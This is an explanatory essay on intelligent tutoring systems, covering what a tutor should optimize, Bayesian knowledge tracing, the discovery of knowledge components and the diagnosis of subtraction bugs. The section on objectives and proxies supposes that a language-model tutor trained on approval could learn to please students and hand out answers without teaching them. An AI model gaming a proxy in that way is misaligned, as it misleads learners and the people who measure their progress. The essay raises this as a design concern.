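# What an AI tutor should optimize: lessons from intelligent tutoring systems

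## What is a tutoring system, and what does it mean to choose its objective?

An intelligent tutoring system (ITS) is a computer program that teaches by setting problems and helping the student during and after each one. Researchers have built them since the 1970s for subjects including school algebra, college physics, programming and the repair of military electronics. Most of them work alongside a teacher and a textbook. Since 2023, developers have also built tutors on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which generate replies instead of picking them from prepared material.

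Whoever builds a tutor of either kind has to choose its objective, the quantity it should maximize. This could be the number of problems the student gets right, or how much better the student does alone next week. These two objectives can call for different replies to the same mistake.

### Four parts and two loops

The standard description divides an ITS into four parts. A subject model holds the concepts and rules that an expert uses to solve problems in the field. A student model keeps a running estimate of the learner state, which is what the student currently knows, misunderstands and can do alone. The program can't observe any of this directly. A teaching module decides what to do next, and an interface is where the student works and the program receives input. *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Kulik and Fletcher, 2016) traces the two models and the teaching module to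 Fletcher's papers of the early 1980s, and says John Anderson's group at Carnegie Mellon University later added the interface.

Two systems with these parts can be completely different inside. Kurt VanLehn's *The Behavior of Tutoring Systems* (2006) argues that they still behave in much the same way, as if each ran two loops. The outer loop runs once per task, a problem that takes from a few minutes to an hour, and chooses the next task. The inner loop runs once per step, a single action on the way to the answer.

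Take the task of solving 3(2x + 4) - 2 = 16. A correct solution might run:

- 6x + 12 - 2 = 16
- 6x + 10 = 16
- 6x = 6
- x = 1

Each line is a step. Suppose a student multiplies the 2x by 3 but not the 4, and so starts with 6x + 4 - 2 = 16. If the student makes no other mistakes, the final answer is x = 7/3. A program without an inner loop receives only this answer and can report only that it is wrong. A program with an inner loop can respond to the error in the first line. VanLehn reserves the name ITS for programs with an inner loop and classifies the others as computer-assisted instruction (CAI).

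Outer loops come in four common designs. The simplest shows a menu and lets the student choose. Another marches through a fixed sequence. Under mastery learning, the program keeps assigning problems from a unit until the evidence says that the student has learned it. The most elaborate design tracks each knowledge component, a unit of skill small enough to practise and estimate separately, and might pick a problem that needs many components the student has mastered and just two that the student has not. (Knowledge tracing is the name for updating those estimates after every response.)

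Inner loops differ mainly in what they offer and when. The program can mark a step right or wrong, explain a particular error, hint at the next step, update its estimate of the student, or go back over the finished solution. Andes, a physics homework tutor, immediately colours each step green or red. SQL-Tutor, for database queries, gives no feedback until the student submits. Sherlock, which taught Air Force technicians to find faults in electronic equipment, commented only after the repair was finished, unless the student was about to damage the equipment or get hurt. Some tutors also work at a finer level than the step. *Intelligent tutoring systems (ITS) for online learning* (VanLehn, 2012) separates tutors that respond to answers, tutors that respond to steps, and tutors that can discuss the reasoning behind a step.

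### From teletype drills to language models

In the spring of 1965, a group at Stanford University began giving 41 fourth-graders daily arithmetic drills on a teletype machine in their classroom. According to *Computer-Assisted Instruction* (Suppes and Morningstar, 1969), the machine responded to a wrong answer by printing "No, try again" and repeating the problem. After a second error it printed the answer and repeated the problem again, and after a third it gave the answer and moved on. The drills had five difficulty levels. Pupils who scored 80 percent or better moved up a level the next day, and those who scored below 60 percent moved down. By the end of June 1969, the program had delivered almost 750,000 arithmetic lessons to pupils in Washington, D.C., and seven states, according to *Computer-Assisted Instruction at Stanford* (Suppes and Jerman). The drill topics included the distributive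 law, the rule that the student above broke, but the program stored percentages and did not represent why a pupil had made an error.

In 1970, Jaime Carbonell contrasted two designs for teaching programs. Conventional programs ran on frames, blocks of text with questions and anticipated answers that a teacher had typed in advance. The alternative was a program that held a network of facts and concepts and used it both to generate questions and to answer the student's. Carbonell's SCHOLAR did this for the geography of South America. *The Effectiveness of an Interactive Map Display in Tutoring Geography* (Collins, Adams and Pew, 1976) describes a later version. When a student listed Lima among the cities of Brazil, the program replied that Lima is in Peru and marked it on a map. The student could also interrupt with a question, such as where the capital of Venezuela was.

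Anderson's group began work on tutors for geometry and for the programming language LISP in 1983, and an algebra tutor followed. At first they mainly wanted to test a theory of how people acquire skills (Anderson, Corbett and colleagues, 1995, *Cognitive Tutors*). The theory held that a skill consists largely of if-then rules, such as "if the goal is to prove two triangles congruent, then set out to prove that the corresponding parts are congruent." The tutors contained enough of these rules to solve every problem themselves, and they matched each of the student's actions against the paths the rules could generate. They also contained faulty rules. One for the student above might be "if the goal is to remove the brackets in a(bx + c), then write abx + c." When a student's action matched a faulty rule, the tutor could print a message about that error.

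In the late 1990s, AutoTutor, from the University of Memphis, began tutoring students through typed conversation. It might ask whether a truck or a car suffers the greater impact in a head-on collision, then statistically compare the student's sentences with the points a good answer should contain. Somebody still had to list those points beforehand. VanLehn illustrates this limit with two essay questions. An ITS can help with "Why is the sky blue?" because experts know what belongs in the answer. With "Why are the blues popular?" it can help only with spelling, grammar and the like, because nobody can anticipate the steps of the argument.

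A language model can respond to both essays. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it had 100 million users within two months, according to *From Search as Learning to Converse for Learning* (Temperini, 2026). Developers started building tutors on such models in 2023. A language model lacks a separate student model and a tested list of expected steps unless its developer adds them.

### Performance, learning and effect size

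Every tutor collects right and wrong answers, but these are an unreliable record of learning, according to the several decades of experiments that Soderstrom and Bjork (2015) review in *Learning Versus Performance*. They define learning as a relatively permanent change in knowledge or behaviour, and performance as what an observer can measure during practice or straight after it.

Learning and performance can change independently. In a 1930 experiment by Tolman and Honzik, rats explored a maze for ten days without a reward and seemed to improve very little. On the eleventh day the experimenters put food at the end, and the rats' errors soon fell to about the level of rats that had found food there all along. They had been learning the maze even though their performance had barely changed. The opposite case, in which performance improves without lasting learning, is more worrying for a tutor.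 Practising one thing in a block usually improves performance during the session, but spreading the practice out usually leads to better retention. Some conditions that produce the most errors during practice also produce the most learning.

So "how well is the student doing?" splits into at least four questions. For the student with the brackets they might be:

- Assisted performance: does the student solve 3(2x + 4) - 2 = 16 while hints are available?
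- Unassisted performance: does the student solve 5(x + 3) - 1 = 24 with the hints switched off?
- Transfer: can the student write the area of a rectangle with sides 3 and 2x + 4 without brackets, having practised only equations?
- Retention: can the student still do these things in a month?

Pan and Bjork (2020) define retention over weeks, months and years, and transfer as the ability to use knowledge in situations unlike those of the training. A tutor collects data on assisted performance as it runs, but measuring retention or transfer requires planning a test. Some early researchers planned one, including Collins and colleagues, who gave their 18 students a paper-and-pencil test three days after the last session with SCHOLAR. The delay was short and the group small, but the students took the test without the program's help.

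Trials usually report their results as an effect size, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely scores vary. If tutored students average 64.6 points on a test, comparison students average 60, and the SD is 20, the effect size is 4.6/20, or 0.23 SD. A trial of individual mathematics tutoring in Chicago high schools found an effect of this size, which Kraft (2020) translates as a move from the 50th to the 59th percentile, or from the 10th to the 15th.

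Whether an effect of 0.23 SD is large depends on what it is compared with. Jacob Cohen's old convention makes 0.2 small and 0.8 large, but it rests on a handful of tightly controlled laboratory experiments, mostly with undergraduates. Effects in schools are typically much smaller. Kraft (2023) finds in *The Effect-Size Benchmark That Matters Most* that 36 percent of effects on standardized tests in randomized education trials fall below 0.05 SD. The median of 0.66 SD that Kulik and Fletcher report for ITSs looks very large by comparison, though it depended a good deal on who wrote the test. Tests that researchers design around their own programme often show effects two to four times as large as broad state tests do, and tests given immediately show larger effects than tests given months later.

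An effect size also depends on what the comparison students were doing. In the 1966–67 evaluation of the Stanford drills, staff at one comparison school saw their pupils' first test results and added 25 minutes of arithmetic a day in grades 4 and 5. Those pupils then gained more than the pupils who used the computer.

### Objectives and proxies

*Regulative Loops, Step Loops and Task Loops* (VanLehn, 2016) later described both loops as cases of one pattern, in which the system compares the student's performance with a gold standard, advises the student on how to get closer to it, and repeats. Choosing an objective largely means choosing that standard, when to make the comparison, and whether the student has help at the time.

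Designers of older tutoring systems mostly chose an objective without writing it down as a single quantity. Even whether a step counted as incorrect depended partly on that objective. VanLehn calls a step incorrect only if the tutor ought to comment on it, given what it is trying to teach. Instructors at two Air Force bases disagreed about which of Sherlock's repair steps were wrong, because one base put more weight on time and the other on the cost of parts. Sherlock therefore displayed messages saying that an action saved time but raised the cost, without judging it right or wrong.

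A tutor cannot measure during a lesson what a student will be able to do alone next month, so it has to work towards a proxy, a measurable stand-in for that goal. Percentage correct is a decent proxy as long as nobody tries to raise it directly, because students ordinarily get algebra right by knowing some algebra. A program that adjusts itself to raise the percentage will find other ways to do so, such as setting easier problems or expanding its hints until they contain the answer, without adding to the student's knowledge. Students can also get correct answers without learning. VanLehn notes that they may guess rapidly until the tutor marks a step as correct, and recalls suspecting, as a volunteer tutor in college, that students were playing dumb to get the solution out of him.

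This pattern is known as Goodhart's law: a measure tends to stop being a good measure once somebody makes it a target. The proxy tracked the goal under ordinary conditions, but optimization changes those conditions. A more powerful search makes the problem worse because it finds more ways to raise the proxy without advancing the goal.

Training a language model is a powerful search of this kind. The model first processes a vast amount of text, assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a training algorithm adjusts billions of internal numbers to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. Since worked algebra solutions are text too, the model learns to continue those. Developers then train it on people's judgements. Raters compare replies, a second model learns to predict which reply they will prefer, and the algorithm shifts the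 language model towards replies with higher predicted approval. For tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics and code, a program can reward the model for correct ones.

None of these signals measures what the reader can do after reading the reply. Approval is an unreliable guide to learning, because Soderstrom and Bjork report that learners tend to mistake smooth performance in practice for learning and can come to prefer conditions in which they learn less. A tutor trained to please its students could well learn to provide those conditions. The obvious alternative is to reward learning itself, but Temperini lists the difficulty of specifying such a reward among the problems researchers had with automatically trained teaching policies before language models.

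### Two replies to one wrong line

If a tutor's objective is a correct written solution, it can simply tell the student who wrote 6x + 4 - 2 = 16 that 3 times 4 is 12, so the line should read 6x + 12 - 2 = 16. It might also carry on to x = 1. This reply is accurate and quick, and a rater might well prefer it to a less direct one. But it gives away what the student was meant to find, which is called answer leakage.

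A tutor whose objective is that the student distributes correctly tomorrow needs to know why the student made the error. The student may believe that a number outside the brackets multiplies only the term next to it, or may know the rule and have slipped, and the written line is the same either way. So this tutor might not mention the 12, and instead ask the student to put x = 2 into 3(2x + 4) and then into 6x + 4. The results, 24 and 16, show that the two expressions are not equal and give the student a reason to look for the error.

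A student who made a careless mistake will probably correct the line within seconds. A student who cannot see the mistake needs an explanation, perhaps using three bags that each hold 2x red marbles and 4 blue ones, which makes 12 blue marbles in all. The tutor then sets another equation with brackets and offers no hints.

With the longer reply, the student spends minutes on a line that a correction would have fixed at once, and some students will find this irritating. It may not teach more, since people do sometimes learn from a plain correction, especially when the mistake came only from inattention. The tutor that supplied the 12 would look better in the day's log, because the student would reach a correct solution sooner and with less effort. To find out which reply taught the student to distribute, somebody would have to set a new problem the next day, such as 4(3x + 2) = 32, and have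 the student solve it without help.

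## How do tutoring systems estimate what a student knows?

A student who turns 3(2x + 4) - 2 = 16 into 6x + 12 - 2 = 16 probably knows how to distribute the 3, but may have copied the line from a neighbour or asked for hints until it appeared. A tutor has to estimate what the student knows from evidence like this. Anderson's group at Carnegie Mellon did this in two steps. Model tracing identifies the rule the student just used, and knowledge tracing then revises the probability that the student knows that rule.

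### Matching a step to a rule

*Modeling Student Knowledge* (Corbett, McLaughlin and Scarpinatto, 2000) describes how the group's later tutors matched students' actions to rules. The student picks a place on the screen to work, such as a cell in a worksheet, and each place has a goal attached. The tutor runs its rules on that goal and generates every action they allow. If the student's action is among them, the tutor accepts it and treats the student as having used the rule that generated it. If not, the tutor reports that it does not recognize the action.

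Often more than one action is correct. To solve 3(2x + 4) - 2 = 16, a student can distribute the 3 first, or can add 2 to both sides to get 3(2x + 4) = 18 and then divide by 3 to get 2x + 4 = 6. Both routes lead to x = 1, and the tutor should accept both, but a correct answer reached by the second route is no evidence about whether the student can distribute.

Sometimes an action fits two rules. When this happened, the first LISP tutor showed a menu where students chose what they were trying to do, for example whether a new variable would hold a list or count the trips round a loop. Students also had to stay on a path that the rules could generate, which kept the number of possible interpretations small enough to follow in real time. Some later versions relaxed this restriction and ran unrecognized code on test cases. Only about 5 percent of the unrecognized solutions worked, according to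 Anderson and colleagues, so the rules missed few correct answers in short programming exercises.

By 2000 the group had mostly stopped matching errors to faulty rules, and its tutors generally rejected a wrong step without diagnosing the misconception behind it. Knowledge tracing works without that diagnosis because it uses which component the step called for and whether the student got the step right.

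### Bayesian knowledge tracing

Corbett and Anderson (1994), in *Knowledge tracing*, set out the method that became standard, now called Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT). They adapted it from a scheme that Richard Atkinson had described in 1972 for teaching foreign-language vocabulary. For each knowledge component, the student is in one of two states, learned or unlearned. The tutor keeps a probability, P(L), that the state is "learned". Four parameters govern how this probability changes:

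- Initial knowledge, P(L0), is the probability that the student knows the component before the first problem that needs it.
- Learning, T, is the probability that a student who doesn't know it learns it at any one opportunity.
- Guess, G, is the probability that a student who doesn't know it gets the step right anyway.
- Slip, S, is the probability that a student who does know it gets the step wrong.

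Developers estimate the four numbers for each component in advance from earlier students' records. Usually only the first attempt at a step counts, and most systems score a request for help as a wrong answer, according to the course notes *KT Learning Lab 1*.

Suppose that for distribution the parameters are P(L0) = 0.3, T = 0.1, G = 0.2 and S = 0.1. A student can get the first problem right by knowing the rule and not slipping (0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27) or by not knowing it and guessing (0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14). The total is 0.41. If the student does get it right, the probability that the student knew the rule is therefore 0.27/0.41, or 0.66. A wrong answer comes from a slip (0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03) or from ignorance (0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56), so after an error the probability is 0.03/0.59, or 0.05. This is Bayes' theorem, and in general:

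- P(L | right) = P(L)(1 - S) / [P(L)(1 - S) + (1 - P(L))G]
- P(L | wrong) = P(L)S / [P(L)S + (1 - P(L))(1 - G)]

The problem was also a chance to learn. So the tutor then moves a tenth of the remaining probability across from "unlearned" to "learned":

- new P(L) = P(L | answer) + (1 - P(L | answer))T

This takes the 0.66 up to 0.69, and the 0.05 up to 0.15. The learning step is the same whether the answer was right or wrong. Here is how the estimate moves over the first few problems:

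| Answers so far | Before the latest answer | After the evidence | After the learning step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Right, right | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Right, right, right | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Wrong | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Right, right, wrong | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.63 |

With these parameters, slips are rarer than guesses, so a wrong answer changes the odds that the student knows the skill more than a right answer does. A right answer multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, while a wrong answer divides them by 8.

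### Stopping at 0.95

For mastery learning, the Carnegie Mellon tutors required P(L) to reach 0.95 for every component in a section. In the example, three right answers in a row are enough.

A student with a P(L) of 0.95 is expected to get about 87 percent of steps right, rather than 95 percent, because of slips (0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.2). A student who just clears the threshold on each of 20 components will, on average, lack one of them.

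Any threshold produces two kinds of error. A student who already knew how to distribute must still do three problems, and has a 27 percent chance of slipping on at least one and being given more. After two right answers and a slip, it takes two more right answers to pass. A student who has no idea how to distribute can also pass by guessing right three times in a row. The chance of this on any given three problems is only 0.8 percent, but the student gets many tries. With these parameters, three right answers in a row always bring the estimate to at least 0.95, however many errors came before, because the learning step after each error keeps the estimate from falling below about 0.11. Raising the threshold to 0.99 would require a fourth right answer from the guessing student, but also from every student who already knew the rule.

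Corbett and colleagues report a test of the whole arrangement with the LISP tutor. Twenty-five students worked to mastery through five sections, which took 38 required problems and an average of 29 extra ones. On the tests, 56 percent reached the level of an A, or 90 percent correct. Among 21 students who did only the required problems, 24 percent reached that level. The difference is large, but the mastery group also solved about 67 problems each, compared with 38 for the others. A third group that got 29 extra problems each, regardless of the tutor's estimates, would help show whether the estimates themselves made a difference.

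The estimates were also somewhat too high. The researchers used them to predict average scores of 94, 89 and 86 percent on three tests, but the students averaged 88, 81 and 81 percent. The researchers concluded that some students had learned rules that worked only inside the tutor. For example, the screen had a skill meter that showed a tick next to each mastered rule, so a student could learn to try whichever operator did not have its tick yet. Forgetting did not seem to explain the gap, since the order in which students had covered the material made no difference to it. Lack of effort did not seem to explain it either, since the students who fell short spent longer on the test than the others.

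The student model most overestimated students with weak factual knowledge of LISP (the correlation was -0.63). In a later experiment, the researchers therefore added explanations of data structures and operators for some students. By the model's estimates, both groups reached mastery after almost the same number of problems, 38.7 with the explanations and 39.8 without them. But on the test that covered this material, students who had the explanations averaged 96 percent, compared with 86 percent for the others. Ninety percent of those with the explanations earned an A, compared with 50 percent of those without.

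In high schools, the mastery threshold often didn't matter much because class time was limited. The algebra tutors capped the number of problems per section and moved students on when they reached the cap. At the group's main Pittsburgh site, an average of 18 percent of students mastered every component in a section.

### Parameters that fit equally well

All of this depends on the four parameters, which developers can't observe directly. They see only right and wrong answers, and different parameter values can predict the same answers. Beck and Chang (2007) showed this in *Identifiability* with three invented sets of parameters that predicted identical performance. It's easy to do the same with the distribution example.

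In the version above, 30 percent of students know the rule at the start and the others guess right 20 percent of the time. In a guessing version, nobody knows the rule at the start and everybody guesses right 41 percent of the time, with learning and slip unchanged. Both versions predict that 41 percent of a class will get the first problem right, 46 percent the second and 50 percent the third, and their predictions also match on every later problem. *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing* shows that this happens because the average curve depends on only three numbers, while the model has four parameters.

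But the versions give very different estimates for individual students. After three right answers, P(L) is 0.98 in the original version and 0.51 in the guessing version, so a tutor using the original would stop giving practice while one using the guessing version would continue.

In *The Misidentified Identifiability Problem of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, Doroudi and Brunskill (2017) replied that this is not really an identifiability problem, and they seem to be right about the mathematics. The average curve omits information that the individual sequences contain. Among students who got the first problem right, the original version predicts that 68 percent will get the second right, and the guessing version predicts 46 percent. Comparing these predictions with enough records of individual students will show which is closer.

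Shchepakin, Sankaranarayanan and Zimmaro point out in *Parametric Constraints for Bayesian Knowledge Tracing from First Principles* that, in practice, the usual fitting algorithm can still settle on a solution that is only locally best, or on parameters that make no sense as guesses and slips. Huang (2015) fitted BKT to the same skill 100 times and got a range of different models. For one skill, BKT predicted answers better than a rival model called FAST, but FAST's guess and slip values were more plausible and more consistent. Some developers cap the guess parameter, for example at 0.3, which would rule out the guessing version above, but only by assumption.

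### Slow learners, fast learners and forgetting

Even well-fitted parameters describe an average student. The tutor in the example applies T = 0.1 to everyone, so its errors vary from student to student.

If a student gets the first three problems wrong and the next three right, the tutor's estimate rises to just above 0.95 and the student moves on. But if this student learns slowly, with T = 0.02, the correct estimate after these six answers is 0.74, so there is about a one in four chance that the student was guessing and moves on without knowing the rule. If the student learns fast, with T = 0.3, the correct estimate reaches 0.96 after five answers. The tutor therefore gives the fast learner slightly too much practice. Its more serious error is giving too little to the slow learner, who was already behind.

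Corbett's group tried to correct for this by giving each student four weights, one per parameter, which the tutor recalculated from the student's errors on the required problems. The overestimates remained, and were largest for the weaker students.

Standard BKT also doesn't model forgetting. A component can go from unlearned to learned but never back, so a student who finished in June with an estimate of 0.98 still has an estimate of 0.98 in September. This assumption was probably harmless in the LISP course, where Anderson's group saw only a little forgetting between lessons, but it's a bad one for a tutor whose objective is retention. The survey *Knowledge Tracing* (2022) describes models in which knowledge decays at different rates for different skills. These models need records of what students did after a gap, which a log from one week's unit will not contain.

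### Finding the right components

A knowledge component is someone's hypothesis that a set of steps draws on one piece of knowledge, and BKT assumes the hypothesis is correct without testing it.

Learning curves are the main way to check whether a component is real. A learning curve plots the error rate on the first opportunity to use a component, then on the second, and so on. If the component is real, errors should fall smoothly. Slides from LearnLab (2019), a research centre with roots at Carnegie Mellon, use a geometry unit as the example. The researchers got a smooth curve when they divided the unit into 12 skills, but not when they treated it as a single skill called "geometry". The signs of a bad component are a curve that isn't smooth or doesn't fall, and problems with unexpected error rates.

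In the algebra tutor, students wrote formulas for the height of a cannonball, such as -16x² + 640x. Errors fell over the first three problems and jumped on the fourth. The first three formulas had no constant term, because the ball started from the ground, but the next three did. The tutor used a single rule for both kinds of formula, while students needed two.

Another curve from the same lesson was jagged. Students had to put a given time into the formula twice per problem. They did worse the first time in each new problem than the second time in the previous one, when they only had to repeat what they had just done. Fitting all the data together gave a learning parameter of 0.44. When Corbett and colleagues separated the two uses of the formula, they got 0.22 for recalling the procedure in a new problem and 0.94 for repeating it. The tutor had therefore been overestimating how fast students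 learned the procedure by a factor of two.

Inspecting curves by eye is slow, so researchers automated part of it. An algorithm called Learning Factors Analysis tries splitting and merging the existing components according to features that people have labelled, and keeps the version that best predicts students' answers. In a set of geometry records from 1996–97, it split the component for the area of a circle into one for finding the area from the radius and another for finding the radius from the area. It did not make this split for rectangles, triangles or parallelograms.

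In *Closing the loop*, Liu and Koedinger guessed that the hidden difficulty was the square root. If so, students should also have trouble finding the side of a square. The original records had no such problems, so Liu and Koedinger checked newer records from 82 tenth-graders. Students got 89 percent of circle problems right when finding the area and 72 percent when finding the radius. For squares, they got 86 percent right when finding the area and 59 percent when finding the side.

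They then built two versions of a geometry tutor and randomly assigned 115 high school students to them. The redesigned version traced the "backward" circle and square problems as separate components. It also added a hint about taking the square root and changed the screen to draw attention to that step. Over three days of practice, students using the redesigned version solved an average of 13.4 backward problems, compared with 5.75 in the control group, in roughly the same total time. Among the 91 students who took both the initial and final tests, scores rose from about 63 to 85 percent with the redesigned version and from 58 to 73 percent in the control group, a difference of 0.47 SD on the final test. The advantage was clearest on the three questions that required a square root.

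This is a good result, since students took the tests without the tutor's help and the prediction was specific. But the hints and the screen changed along with the components, so the experiment can't separate the better student model's effect from theirs. A teacher who had noticed the square root problem might have achieved much of the gain with a worksheet.

*Using Data-Driven Discovery of Better Student Models to Improve Student Learning* (Koedinger, Stamper and colleagues, 2013) reports on an earlier redesign of a geometry unit. Students using the redesigned unit reached mastery in 25 percent less time and did better on the skills it targeted.

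### Counting answers, and neural networks

BKT is not the only way to do the estimating. Logistic models skip the hidden state and predict the next answer from a count of past ones. The Additive Factors Model, which Learning Factors Analysis uses to compare sets of components, adds up the student's general ability, the easiness of the component and the amount of practice so far. Performance Factors Analysis, which Philip Pavlik, Hao Cen and Kenneth Koedinger proposed in 2009, counts successes and failures separately:

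- log-odds of a right answer = β + γ × (past right answers) + ρ × (past wrong answers)

With β = -0.5, γ = 0.4 and ρ = 0.1, a student with three right answers and one wrong has log-odds of 0.8, or a 69 percent chance of getting the next one right. If a step needs two components, the model adds the terms for both, which is awkward to do in BKT. The basic version ignores order, so a student who made one error and then got three right has the same 69 percent chance as a student who got three right and then made an error. BKT with the parameters used earlier would give these students 0.96 and 0.89.

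Deep knowledge tracing, which Chris Piech and colleagues introduced in 2015, uses a recurrent neural network to process a student's full sequence of exercises and answers. The network updates a long list of internal numbers after each answer and uses them to predict the student's chance of getting each exercise right. Nobody has to specify how practice on one skill affects another. But none of the numbers represents a particular skill, such as knowing how to distribute, so a teacher can't inspect them to see what the student knows.

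Researchers usually score such predictions by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a common set of school mathematics records, Piech and colleagues reported 0.86 for their neural network, against 0.69 for the best published BKT result, but they were comparing a very flexible model with a very plain one. Khajah, Lindsey and Mozer (2016), in *How Deep Is Knowledge Tracing?*, extended BKT to account for forgetting and differences in student ability, and to discover skills from the data. The extended model did about as well as the neural network. Gervet, Koedinger and colleagues (2020), in *When Is Deep Learning the Best Approach to Knowledge Tracing?*, found that logistic models with well-chosen inputs predicted best on data sets of moderate size, while deep models predicted best on very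 large ones and where exact timing mattered. Standard BKT did worse than both, though it remains in wide use, no doubt partly because people can interpret it.

Researchers have since tried using language models to estimate what students know from what they say in conversation. This approach also depends on the list of knowledge components. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) warn in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* that if the list is wrong or too coarse, the estimates can be consistent and still wrong for teaching.

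### Better predictions and better teaching

Most of this competition has been about predicting the next answer in old records, but a tutor needs the estimate to decide what the student should do now and when to stop. If students get 85 percent of steps right, a program that always predicts "right" will be correct 85 percent of the time and useless for either decision. *Better Model, Worse Predictions* uses simulated students to show that picking the most accurate additive factor model and then reading its parameters as evidence of learning can mislead. Comparatively few studies have tested how well tracing models work for deciding, from a handful of answers, when to stop practice, according to *Investigating Knowledge Tracing Models using Simulated Students* (2021).

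The direct test is to change the student model in a working tutor and see whether students learn more. *Evaluating a Data-Driven Redesign Process for Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Lyu, Borchers and colleagues, 2026) did this for four units of a middle-school mathematics tutor. It followed a procedure from *A General Multi-method Approach to Design-Loop Adaptivity in Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Huang, Aleven and colleagues, 2020). An earlier, similar redesign had raised learning in a one-month high school study. Unlike the geometry researchers, Lyu's group chose units by topic, without first looking for ones that seemed likely to benefit.

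The researchers found skills that the tutor had missed. Students found it harder to read a point between the labelled lines of a graph than one on a line. In equations, they found negative terms harder than positive ones and had trouble treating -x as -1x. The new version of the tutor tracked these skills separately, chose problems that targeted the ones a student had not mastered, and filled in the remaining steps of a problem once the student had mastered all the skills those steps required.

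The 123 students used each version for three days, in random order, and took tests with all help switched off. They mastered more components with the new version according to the tutor's own BKT estimates (8.96 against 7.30). On the tests, they gained 20 percentage points with the new version and 21 with the old, a difference that was far from statistically significant. There was also no reliable sign that the new version reduced unnecessary practice.

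The count of mastered components was higher in the new version largely because it had five more components to count. Average estimated mastery per component was almost the same, at 0.69 and 0.67. Someone who looked only at the student model would have reported a benefit that the tests did not show. The test results don't prove that the redesign was useless, since students had only six sessions of 20 to 25 minutes for four units and the tests included no questions on reading between the lines of a graph. A longer trial that included such questions might well find a benefit.

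## Does diagnosing a student's misconception improve teaching?

If a student works out 52 - 38 and writes 26, knowledge tracing lowers its estimate of the student's skill at borrowing by the same amount as if the student had written 91. But 26 has an obvious explanation: the student couldn't take 8 from 2 in the units column, so took 2 from 8 instead. In the 1970s and 1980s, many researchers expected that tutoring programs would teach better if they could find such explanations. The programs became quite good at finding them, but there is much less evidence that students learned more as a result.

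### Bugs in subtraction

John Seely Brown and Richard Burton set out the idea in 1978, with a diagnostic program called BUGGY. They borrowed the word "bug" from programming for a small change to the correct procedure that reproduces a student's wrong answers. Burton's 1982 program, DEBUGGY, automated the search for the bug, or combination of bugs, that best matched a student's whole test.

The standard for a match was strict. To say that a student has a bug, according to Brown and VanLehn (1980), in *Repair Theory*, is to predict which problems the student will get wrong and also the digits of the wrong answers. Slips, such as carelessly writing 7 - 3 = 5, don't count as bugs. Here is what the correct procedure and four known bugs produce on three problems:

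| Procedure | 78 - 35 | 52 - 38 | 364 - 129 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 43 | 14 | 235 |
| Smaller-From-Larger: takes the smaller digit from the larger in every column | 43 | 26 | 245 |
| Zero-Instead-of-Borrow: writes 0 wherever the top digit is too small | 43 | 20 | 240 |
| Borrow-No-Decrement: adds ten to a column but takes nothing from the next one | 43 | 24 | 245 |
| Always-Borrow-Left: borrows from the leftmost column | 43 | 14 | 145 |

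The first problem needs no borrowing, so every procedure gives the correct answer. The second distinguishes three of the bugs, but Always-Borrow-Left also gives the correct answer, because a two-column problem has only the leftmost column to borrow from. On the third, Smaller-From-Larger and Borrow-No-Decrement both give 245, since 9 - 4 and 14 - 9 are both 5. A single wrong answer often fits several bugs, so a diagnostic test needs a carefully chosen mix of problems.

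The researchers analyzed several thousand subtraction tests by hand to build DEBUGGY's library of 104 bugs (VanLehn, 1987, *Student Modelling*). Most of these bugs are rare. In a sample of 375 students with bugs, only six had Always-Borrow-Left, and VanLehn (1987), in *Towards a Theory of Impasse-driven Learning*, calls that moderately common. Other groups found 68 bugs in adding fractions and 57 in adding and subtracting signed numbers.

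A library like this has to be nearly complete. If a student's bug isn't in it, the program will try to fit some combination of other bugs to the answers, and the diagnosis may be entirely wrong. One alternative, used by a system called ACM, was to store a list of conditions and a list of actions and assemble faulty rules from them during diagnosis. With P conditions and A actions, ACM could represent about A × 2^P bugs, so 10 conditions and 4 actions would give about 4,000. A system with so many candidates will miss fewer students' bugs, but it will also more often find several that fit the same test answers.

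### Where bugs come from

Brown and VanLehn developed repair theory to explain why students have these bugs and not others. The theory starts from a procedure with a piece missing because the student forgot it or nobody has taught it yet.

Suppose a student has never learned to borrow. On 52 - 38 the student's procedure calls for taking 8 from 2, which the student believes is impossible. Brown and VanLehn call this an impasse. A computer program would typically stop there, but a student in a test usually improvises. The theory contains a short list of general-purpose repairs, and four of them apply here:

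- Skip the column and leave a blank.
- Give up on the problem.
- Swap the two digits, which gives 26 and is Smaller-From-Larger.
- Go back to counting. If you have two apples and somebody takes eight, you have none left, which gives 20 and is Zero-Instead-of-Borrow.

The theory also needs "critics", which reject repairs whose results look wrong even to the student, such as a blank in the middle of an answer. The critic for blanks keeps the theory from predicting a bug that nobody has observed and that experts consider absurd. But it also rules out leaving a blank instead of borrowing, which some students do. In one demonstration, three missing pieces and the four repairs generated eleven procedures, eight of which the researchers had seen in students' work.

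If a bug is an improvised repair, a student might choose a different repair on the next problem. Brown and VanLehn predicted this before they had evidence of it, which VanLehn later found. One student began a test by borrowing without reducing any other column, then borrowed correctly on two problems, and then started borrowing from the leftmost column. The student did not know which column to borrow from when there were more than two, and this single gap explains what look like two bugs and a correct method.

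VanLehn traces this gap to the students' textbooks, which all introduced borrowing with two-column problems only, where "the next column" and "the leftmost column" are the same. This is a useful discovery, but the obvious remedy is to add a three-column example to the book, which doesn't require a program that diagnoses each student.

### How many students have a stable bug

In one of VanLehn's studies, 49 percent of third-graders, 27 percent of fourth-graders and 13 percent of fifth-graders had a stable subtraction bug, while 19, 39 and 60 percent, respectively, had no bugs. The remaining students, about a third of the third- and fourth-graders and a quarter of the fifth-graders, made errors that a stable bug didn't explain. A tutor that relied on stable bugs would give these students either no feedback or the wrong feedback.

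When VanLehn retested students with stable bugs two days later, they often had the same bug, and some had the same bug on tests six months apart. VanLehn suggests that these students have learned their own repairs as rules, just as they learn correct rules from a teacher's examples.

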